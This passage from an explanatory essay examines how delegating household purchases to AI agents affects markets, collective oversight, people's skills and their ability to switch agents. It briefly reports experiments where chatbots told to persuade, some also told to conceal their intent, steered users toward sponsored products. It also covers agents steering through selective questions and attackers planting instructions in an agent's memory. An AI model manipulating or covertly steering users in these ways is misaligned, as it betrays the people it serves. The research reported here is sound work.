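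The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times. Unlike in the mock shop, the leading models showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of the search results, so biases seem to depend on both the model and how the market works.

Accepting the first adequate offer can be sensible for someone in a hurry. But if millions of agents do it, businesses compete on speed instead of price or quality. A regional internet company whose staff answer enquiries within an hour would lose customers to a national provider whose software answers within a second, even if every household would have been happy to wait.

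Total customer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 when agents received 100 search results instead of three. But some agents came close to the best possible outcome when the researchers gave them the three best matches at the start. The models date from 2025, the customers were invented, and newer agents may compare offers more thoroughly.

### What keeps choices different

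Current AI products give more varied recommendations than the idea of monoculture suggests. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each. When they compared two ChatGPT answers to the same question, only 18% of all the products named appeared in both. The figure was 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the comparison counted different names for the same phone as different phones.

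This is good evidence against the fear that everyone will receive the same recommendation. But random variety doesn't reflect what households want. If an agent recommends a phone to a random 60% of people, the phone ends up with about 60% of the market, and who gets it depends on chance. Variety that comes from people's own reasons is more useful for oversight, because companies and officials can then learn something about those reasons from the total.

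Personal instructions can supply such variety. In the mock shop, telling agents to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge. But instructions add variety only if they differ between households. If a million households all ask their agents to keep the bill down, their choices will be more alike than they would have been with no instruction, because some households would have kept what they had out of habit.

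Rival agents help to the extent that they give different advice, as the three models did about the Fitbit. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno therefore consider a monoculture of advice possible but not inevitable. They expect it to depend on measurable factors, such as how concentrated the providers are, how similar their models' answers are, how far each agent adapts to its user, and how often people act on the advice. Distrust of algorithms would also weaken the monoculture.

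There is little evidence that an agent's memory of its user makes its choices more distinctive, though in principle it should. On Habermolt, agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found only weak individual preferences among agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It suggests that the agents may share underlying models and that their owners rarely specify tastes. Richer, lasting memory could partly restore individual preferences, according to the paper. Most earlier research on the diversity of AI answers did not examine memory, according to *MemBubble* (2026).

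Researchers could test this by giving each volunteer's agent the same shopping list twice, once with its memory of the user and once without, and comparing how strongly the agents' purchases correlate in each case. If memory made no difference, personalisation would do little to keep markets varied.

### Whom the agent works for

Choices can also become alike because the provider wants them to. Meta plans to take a fee on sales through Muse, and OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, warns that companies may steer agents to put company interests ahead of users'. An agent may know a household's finances and how much the household is willing to pay, which would be very useful to a seller.

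In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far such steering could go. They randomly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 frequent readers each choose a book to keep. If sponsorship had no effect, readers would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book |
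|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Persuading chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference. Fewer than a quarter of the people who used the persuading chatbot without labels noticed any bias. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship afterwards, most people who had chosen to keep their book over a $1 bonus still kept it. The experiment shows that models can persuade people when a company instructs them to, but it doesn't show what companies now do. An agent that buys without asking would not need to persuade anyone.

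A provider could also influence the choice through the questions its agent asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated shoppers. If the agent asks a household about download speed but never about repairs, the fastest provider wins, even though the household answers honestly and the agent ranks the offers honestly by those answers. An inspector who looked only for paid boosts in the ranking would miss this influence.

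Users can defend themselves against a model's preference for sponsored products by adding a short instruction. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), roughly twenty words eliminated the preference in all twelve models tested, except for harmful products, which the paper leaves to policy. But someone has to think of adding the instruction, and most people in the book experiment didn't know there was anything to defend against.

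In a policy brief, Stanford HAI proposes that the companies that build and operate consumer agents owe users a legal duty of loyalty, particularly in areas such as finance and health care. As fiduciaries, these companies would have to put users' interests before their own, as trustees and lawyers must do for their clients. Stanford HAI also points out that no rule currently requires the companies to disclose their conflicts of interest.

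A duty of loyalty seems better than labels here because it forbids steering instead of relying on users to resist it. Enforcing the duty would require tests, since users rarely notice steering. A regulator could randomly switch sellers' fees on and off in a copy of the agent and see whether its choices or the questions it asks changed. However, even perfectly loyal agents would not help the villages.

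### Institutions that watch totals

Defenders of delegation can reply that collective oversight has rarely depended on attentive consumers. Inspectors test milk for bacteria and auditors examine banks' balance sheets so that consumers don't have to. Courts hear claims from people injured by products, journalists investigate, and voters can remove a government that ignores the problem. These institutions can act on totals that no household sees, even if households don't read their agents' messages.

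The argument that small delegations add up to lost control assumes that no institution takes over the monitoring. Europe provides a recent counterexample. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the first chatbot to receive that designation, as Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. ChatGPT's total number of users triggered the designation. The law applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

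OpenAI must now deal with systemic risks, including risks to online shoppers, and give independent auditors and researchers access. There is no record yet of how well this works. *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, puts the compliance deadline at January 2027. Because the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, it is less clear how far the duties cover a Dot that cancels a contract.

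Institutions still need to learn that something is wrong, and people complain less when they stop checking. A court needs a claimant who knows about an injury and a defendant who caused it, but the regional company's closure has 67,000 small causes. Elections are held every few years, so a vote may come too late to save a company that has already sold its cables.

### The streets of Leonia

Navigation apps provide a documented case of an institution correcting the combined effect of many delegated choices. Leonia, New Jersey, is a borough of little more than a square mile near the George Washington Bridge into New York. For years, a few commuters who knew the back streets cut through it when the highway was slow. Then the apps made the shortcut available to anyone who used them. A resident told CBS News for *Communities fight back against congestion-causing traffic apps* that it could take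 10 or 15 minutes to get out of her driveway.

Each driver had acted sensibly, and each app had worked well for its driver. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns' streets* attributes the conflict to public planners trying to manage traffic as a whole while apps are designed to improve each driver's trip.

Residents and the police noticed the problem, though the drivers had no need to. Leonia's police chief, Tom Rowe, said navigation apps steered thousands of cars a day into the borough, which had only 18 officers (WNYC, *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners*, 2018). From 22 January 2018, the borough banned non-residents from most of its streets at rush hour. Residents displayed a tag, outsiders risked a $200 fine, and state-owned roads stayed open (SSTI, *When Waze clogs the streets, can communities close them to outsiders?*, 2018).

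The ban worked at first, though the evidence covers only about four months. Rowe told the South China Morning Post that the navigation company Waze had been very cooperative and had updated its app to show the closures (*Little town near New York shuts its streets*). By May the restrictions had pushed traffic back onto the main roads, and nearby Weehawken had adopted similar ones, according to the public broadcaster BTPM (2018). But local businesses complained within weeks that they were losing customers, and the borough promised clearer signs, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018).

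A correction that helps one town may not help the region. The commuters Leonia turned away went back to sitting in traffic on the main roads, and they had no vote there. In August 2022, France issued a national decree meant to stop apps from encouraging heavy through traffic on secondary roads. AlgorithmWatch's article, published after the decree, still describes the problem as unsolved.

Leonia had advantages that the villages on the regional company's network lack. Anyone could see the cars, the harm fell on neighbours who could complain together, and the borough controlled the streets and could reverse a bad decision by taking down the signs. Customers can't be seen leaving an internet provider, and the villages control nothing that the agents need. Institutions can correct totals even when users aren't paying attention, but they do it best when the problem is visible and they control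 something the agents depend on.

### Who may see the logs

Agents could make the total effect of many separate choices easier to see, because they keep records that human shoppers never did. A regulator that collects switching figures already knows how many customers left the regional company. From agents' logs, it could also learn why they left. It might find, for example, that most agents never opened the company's offer. An agent's written explanation would be weaker evidence than the record of what it opened, since position on the page influenced agents even when they were told to ignore it.

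At present the full records belong to the companies that run the agents. Outsiders can question a chatbot through the interface companies provide for software developers, but they may be studying a different product from the one the public uses. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT's public website and its developer interface a fraction of a second apart. On average, the two answers shared only 12% of their source websites, and 61% of pairs shared none. Data from the developer interface also showed that ChatGPT's search returned about 37 pages per question, of which the answer cited about three. An auditor who wants to know what an agent passed over therefore needs the company's records.

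Komaitis and Chowdhury say such records would have to show which agent acted, for whom, on what authority and for how long. Engineers are already drafting standards for identifying agents and passing permissions between them. Komaitis and Chowdhury worry that these standards will develop separately, with no shared model of accountability.

Giving officials every log would create a new privacy risk, since a household's purchases can reveal an illness or money troubles. Most collective oversight needs only counts, such as how many agents left each provider each month and how many never saw its offer. Someone would have to add up these counts across companies, because Meta sees only the switches Muse makes and OpenAI sees only those Dots make.

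Statistical agencies often withhold figures for very small groups to protect privacy. But a rule against publishing any count below 50 would hide a wrong fee that affects only the 20 households in one village. A regulator could see the small counts in confidence and publish only the large ones, though the village would then depend on the regulator to act.

When agents behave alike, a problem can be easier to correct once an institution has found it. A company can change its agents' default behaviour for everyone in one update, whereas nobody could persuade 67,000 households one at a time to consider the villages. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that the public should have a say in such shared decisions, including whether to build a system at all, what data it learns from, what its training rewards and how it behaves in use.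 They offer a framework for judging ways to combine people's preferences, not a tested procedure.

One such default could have agents tell a household when it is about to leave the only provider serving a village, and how many other customers have left that month. The household could still take the $55 plan, but it would have the figure its agent lacked, and residents who wanted the network to survive would have time to ask for a hearing before the company sold its equipment.

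## Whether people could take the decisions back

A warning of that kind is useful only if people can still take the decisions back. A household can switch off its agent in a minute, and if it could then choose an internet provider as well as it used to, the number of decisions it had handed over would matter much less. But its members may have forgotten how to choose. They may also be unable to leave one company's agent without losing years of instructions and records, and businesses may no longer serve customers who don't have an agent.

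### Bainbridge's ironies

RAND's Boudreaux gave lost skills as one reason people might never regain control. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the problem decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automated what they could and left people to watch the machinery and take over if it failed. Bainbridge pointed out that manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may handle the plant like a beginner. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

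Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it, and operators learn how an industrial plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Most adults who use Muse today learned to compare prices before they had an agent, but their children may not.

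The comparison is also less alarming when it comes to preparation time. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time, but a household that takes back the choice of its internet contract usually has weeks to read up on the offers.

Bainbridge's main remedy was practice, either through a short period of manual control in each shift or on a simulator. The most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because operators would so rarely have to step in. A household could copy this without losing much time. If delegating 40 small decisions a week saves 69 hours a year, making four of them by hand each week would take only about seven of those hours.

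### Whether overseeing wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue a goal while supervising the agent. The agent produces plans and actions faster than the user can review them, so the user relies on shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. The user then has fewer occasions to look for evidence or weigh alternatives, and gets worse at both.

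They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may favour confident, oversimplified summaries, which users then examine even less.

This argument combines lapses in monitoring with loss of skill. A lapse in monitoring may end as soon as the person stops relying on the agent, but a lost skill has to be relearned. The evidence on AI that Mitchell and colleagues cite includes programmers' reports of their own difficulties and brain recordings of people writing essays with a chatbot. This evidence is more informative about people who are using AI than about people who have stopped.

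Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, mostly with workplaces in mind. Some would also suit a household:

| Remedy | Example | Use at home |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record your own choice before seeing the agent's | Practical for a hotel or a contract |
| Decision design | Review related actions as one batch | A weekly list of purchases |
| Behavioural monitoring | Check whether people spend less time on reviews but approve as much | Possible for the company, at a cost in privacy |
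| Training and exercises | Regularly do the task without AI | A few decisions a week by hand |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation | Little use to most families |
| Role design | Keep the reviewer separate from whoever benefits from approval | Difficult, since the user is both |

Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This reply is weaker for an agent that only finds a cheaper offer and reports it. The second view is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that these help but rely on the abilities that users are losing, and that no screen design cures the fatigue of a long session. The third is that well-aligned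 AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on people's preferences depends on ratings from the same worn-down users.

They acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. A company that sells convenience therefore has little reason to adopt the more demanding remedies unless customers or regulators ask for them.

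### Satellite navigation and memory

Choosing a route is probably the everyday decision that people have handed over most fully to machines. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, estimated the lifetime hours of GPS use of 50 regular drivers in Montreal. The drivers then learned where objects lay in two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. Those who had used GPS more tended to notice fewer landmarks (r = −0.22 for map quality and −0.26 for landmarks noticed) and draw poorer maps of one maze. Both correlations are weak, and the one for map quality accounts for only about 5% of the variation between drivers. Lifetime use correlated significantly, in the statistical sense, with five of the eleven measures of navigation.

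Thirteen of the drivers came back about three years later. Those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime tended to show a steeper decline in map drawing (r = −0.52, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to −0.21). Following the same people over time gives better evidence than comparing different people once, but the group was very small, and nobody had assigned them to use navigation more or less.

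People with poor spatial memory might simply use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because heavy users rated their sense of direction no lower than light users did. But the drivers' self-ratings poorly predicted how they did in the mazes, so some may have relied on GPS because they were bad at finding their way, even though they didn't rate themselves as bad.

*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), a review of 23 studies, found small negative links between satellite navigation use and both knowledge of surroundings (r = −0.18) and self-rated sense of direction (r = −0.25). It found no significant link with success in reaching a destination, though most experiments on this tested people while they were using the device. Six experiments measured what people learned about a place. Navigation users did worse than the comparison group in two, better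 in two and about the same in two. In the only experiment that lasted months, navigation users did no worse than others, but Miola and colleagues rated it at high risk of bias.

Later studies also found little evidence of a large loss of skill. Stieger, Volsa and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Cognition in the Field*, followed 217 adults in Canada and Australia for two weeks and found no significant link between their spatial abilities and their self-reported or phone-logged use of Google Maps. However, two weeks of use may be a poor measure of a lifetime's habit. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025), heavier GPS users rated their sense of direction lower but did not navigate worse in tests. One explanation the paper offers is that these drivers had developed their abilities before the devices became common. If so, Bainbridge's worry about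 later generations would still stand.

People who delegate a decision may still be able to relearn what they no longer know. A driver who follows instructions through a town may learn little about its streets but could still learn them in a week without the device. Likewise, a household could lose track of which internet companies serve its region but still be able to compare their offers. One household can easily recover that knowledge. Its absence could still weaken collective oversight, because people who have never heard of a regional company won't notice that it is in trouble.

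### Endoscopists before and after AI

Researchers can test this more directly in medicine, by comparing how well doctors do a task before and after they start using AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

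The researchers compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, in about the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

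A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes that winter. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they carried out almost twice as many of the examinations under study. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those high rates had been partly luck. With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before AI was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps the patients or the working conditions had changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also objected that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent on the inspection, which affects how much they find.

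Budzyń and two colleagues later described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study and treated it as an early signal.

A Norwegian trial came closer to the question of taking a task back. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

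| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. But the estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had more than a year of further practice between those periods, which could have hidden a loss.

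Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. AI may also have caused no loss in Poland. Either way, the better evidence on reversal is mildly reassuring, at least for people who learned the task before using AI. For beginners, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that AI in initial training improved doctors' later results, but they studied only six doctors.

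### Skills that people can do without

Some skills are not worth keeping. Few people regret forgetting how to work out a square root by hand, and a household loses very little by forgetting how to hunt for discount codes. In a letter replying to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who spends less effort on spotting growths may spend more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do next. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when AI is absent or misleading, so they want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice without it.

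Overseeing a task can also require different skills from doing it. Someone can judge a new kitchen without being able to fit a cupboard. Bainbridge argued that when a computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person can't check each step and can only judge whether the decisions are acceptable. But she doubted this was workable, since designers may have brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

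How far the skills overlap depends on the decision. A household can tell that a video call keeps freezing without knowing anything about contracts, but it needs some experience of contracts to notice a clause that lets the price rise after six months. The programming experiment described earlier fits this, since advanced programmers fixed far more of the agent's hidden defects than beginners did.

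A group also doesn't need everyone to keep a skill. If only 2% of the regional company's 400,000 customers still compared contracts themselves, those 8,000 people would be more than enough to publish comparisons and warn the others. But they would have to include people whom others trust and can find, such as the staff of a consumer organisation.

### Small decisions that train judgement

Michael Schrage of MIT argues that every delegation is a choice about which forms of judgement people practise, according to a summary by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. The argument is theoretical and leaves open which household decisions matter for collective choices.

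If a household keeps only a few decisions, those that prepare people for collective choices seem better candidates than a random selection. Choosing detergent probably teaches a voter very little, but comparing internet contracts helps prepare people for a broadband referendum by showing them which companies serve the area and how much they value reliability. Planning journeys shows people where the trains no longer run. Disputing a bill may teach them how a complaint works and when to take it to a regulator. Small decisions that involve other people, such as arranging shifts at a volunteer event, give practice in compromise.

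Nobody seems to have tested whether delegating such decisions makes people worse at judging public questions. The effect could be small, because many people learn little from contracts they renew without reading. An agent that explained its choices might even teach them more than they learn now.

An experiment could give agents to a random half of several thousand households for two years. Researchers would then ask both halves to choose among twelve internet offers and to assess the arguments in a local broadband referendum. They would need to test the agent users while they still had the agents and again some months after giving them up, because the two tests may give different results, as the colonoscopy studies show. Studying children who had never made such choices would take much longer.

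### Moving to another agent

Even people who have kept their skills may find it hard to leave an agent. Suppose a household has spent two years teaching its agent about allergies, budgets and the hotels it likes. A rival costs $5 a month less, but teaching it the same things would take ten hours. If the household values its time at $20 an hour, those hours are worth $200, and the saving would take 40 months to cover them. If the household could transfer its instructions in half an hour, the saving would cover that time in two months. Each month with the old agent adds to what the household would have to teach a new one, so leaving gets harder even if the old agent doesn't improve.

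A list of past purchases would help a household leaving its agent only a little. The household would also want its standing rules, what the agent had learned about its tastes, and any unfinished tasks, such as a refund request. It would be useful to know which of these Muse and Dots let departing users take with them, and whether a rival agent could read them.

Someone who wants to go back to deciding without an agent needs a list of every contract the agent has signed, their renewal dates, the accounts it has opened and how to log in to them. Without that list, a household could switch off its agent and discover months later that nobody had renewed the insurance.

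Existing law covers part of this. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, lets people obtain personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form and pass it to a rival. European regulators interpret such data to include records of how a person used a service, but not conclusions the company drew from those records. A user in France could therefore probably demand a Dot's list of purchases, but perhaps not its conclusion, possibly built up over two years, that the family prefers quiet hotels.

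Transfers also carry a security risk. If an attacker had hidden an instruction in the old agent's memory, the new agent could import it and mistake it for something the user wants. The new company would have to screen the imported file or ask the user to confirm the important rules again.

People who switch agents are still delegating their decisions, but being able to switch gives them some power over the firm that runs the agent. A firm that managed connections for 80,000 of the regional company's customers would have to be more careful about how it ranked offers if those customers could leave in half an hour.

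### When businesses no longer expect people

It is even harder to stop using agents if businesses have reorganised around them. Suppose an internet provider pays $50,000 a month to staff a telephone line, however few people call. If 40,000 customers rely on the line, it costs $1.25 per customer. If agents take over most of the calls and only 4,000 customers still rely on it, the cost rises to $12.50 per customer, and the provider may close the line.

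It would make sense for a company to reopen its phone line if 40,000 customers wanted to phone again. But each household that gives up its agent finds that nobody answers, and so goes back to the agent. Even if every household preferred the old arrangement, none could restore it alone. Individual skill and easy transfers between agents don't solve this problem, because there is no longer anyone at the company for people to deal with.

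Cash is a partial precedent. People who remember how to pay in cash still can't do so in a shop that accepts only cards. New York City and Philadelphia responded by requiring most shops to take cash, which keeps the option open for people who need it, at the shops' expense. A similar rule could require internet providers, banks and insurers to keep letting people buy, complain and cancel without an agent.

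Such a rule would matter most where the service is essential and a replacement would take long to build. A health insurer that dealt only with agents could leave people without cover during an outage, whereas a hotel that did so would merely inconvenience them. Each year, a regulator could test the alternative by asking a few hundred volunteers to change provider without an agent and recording how many succeed and how long they take.
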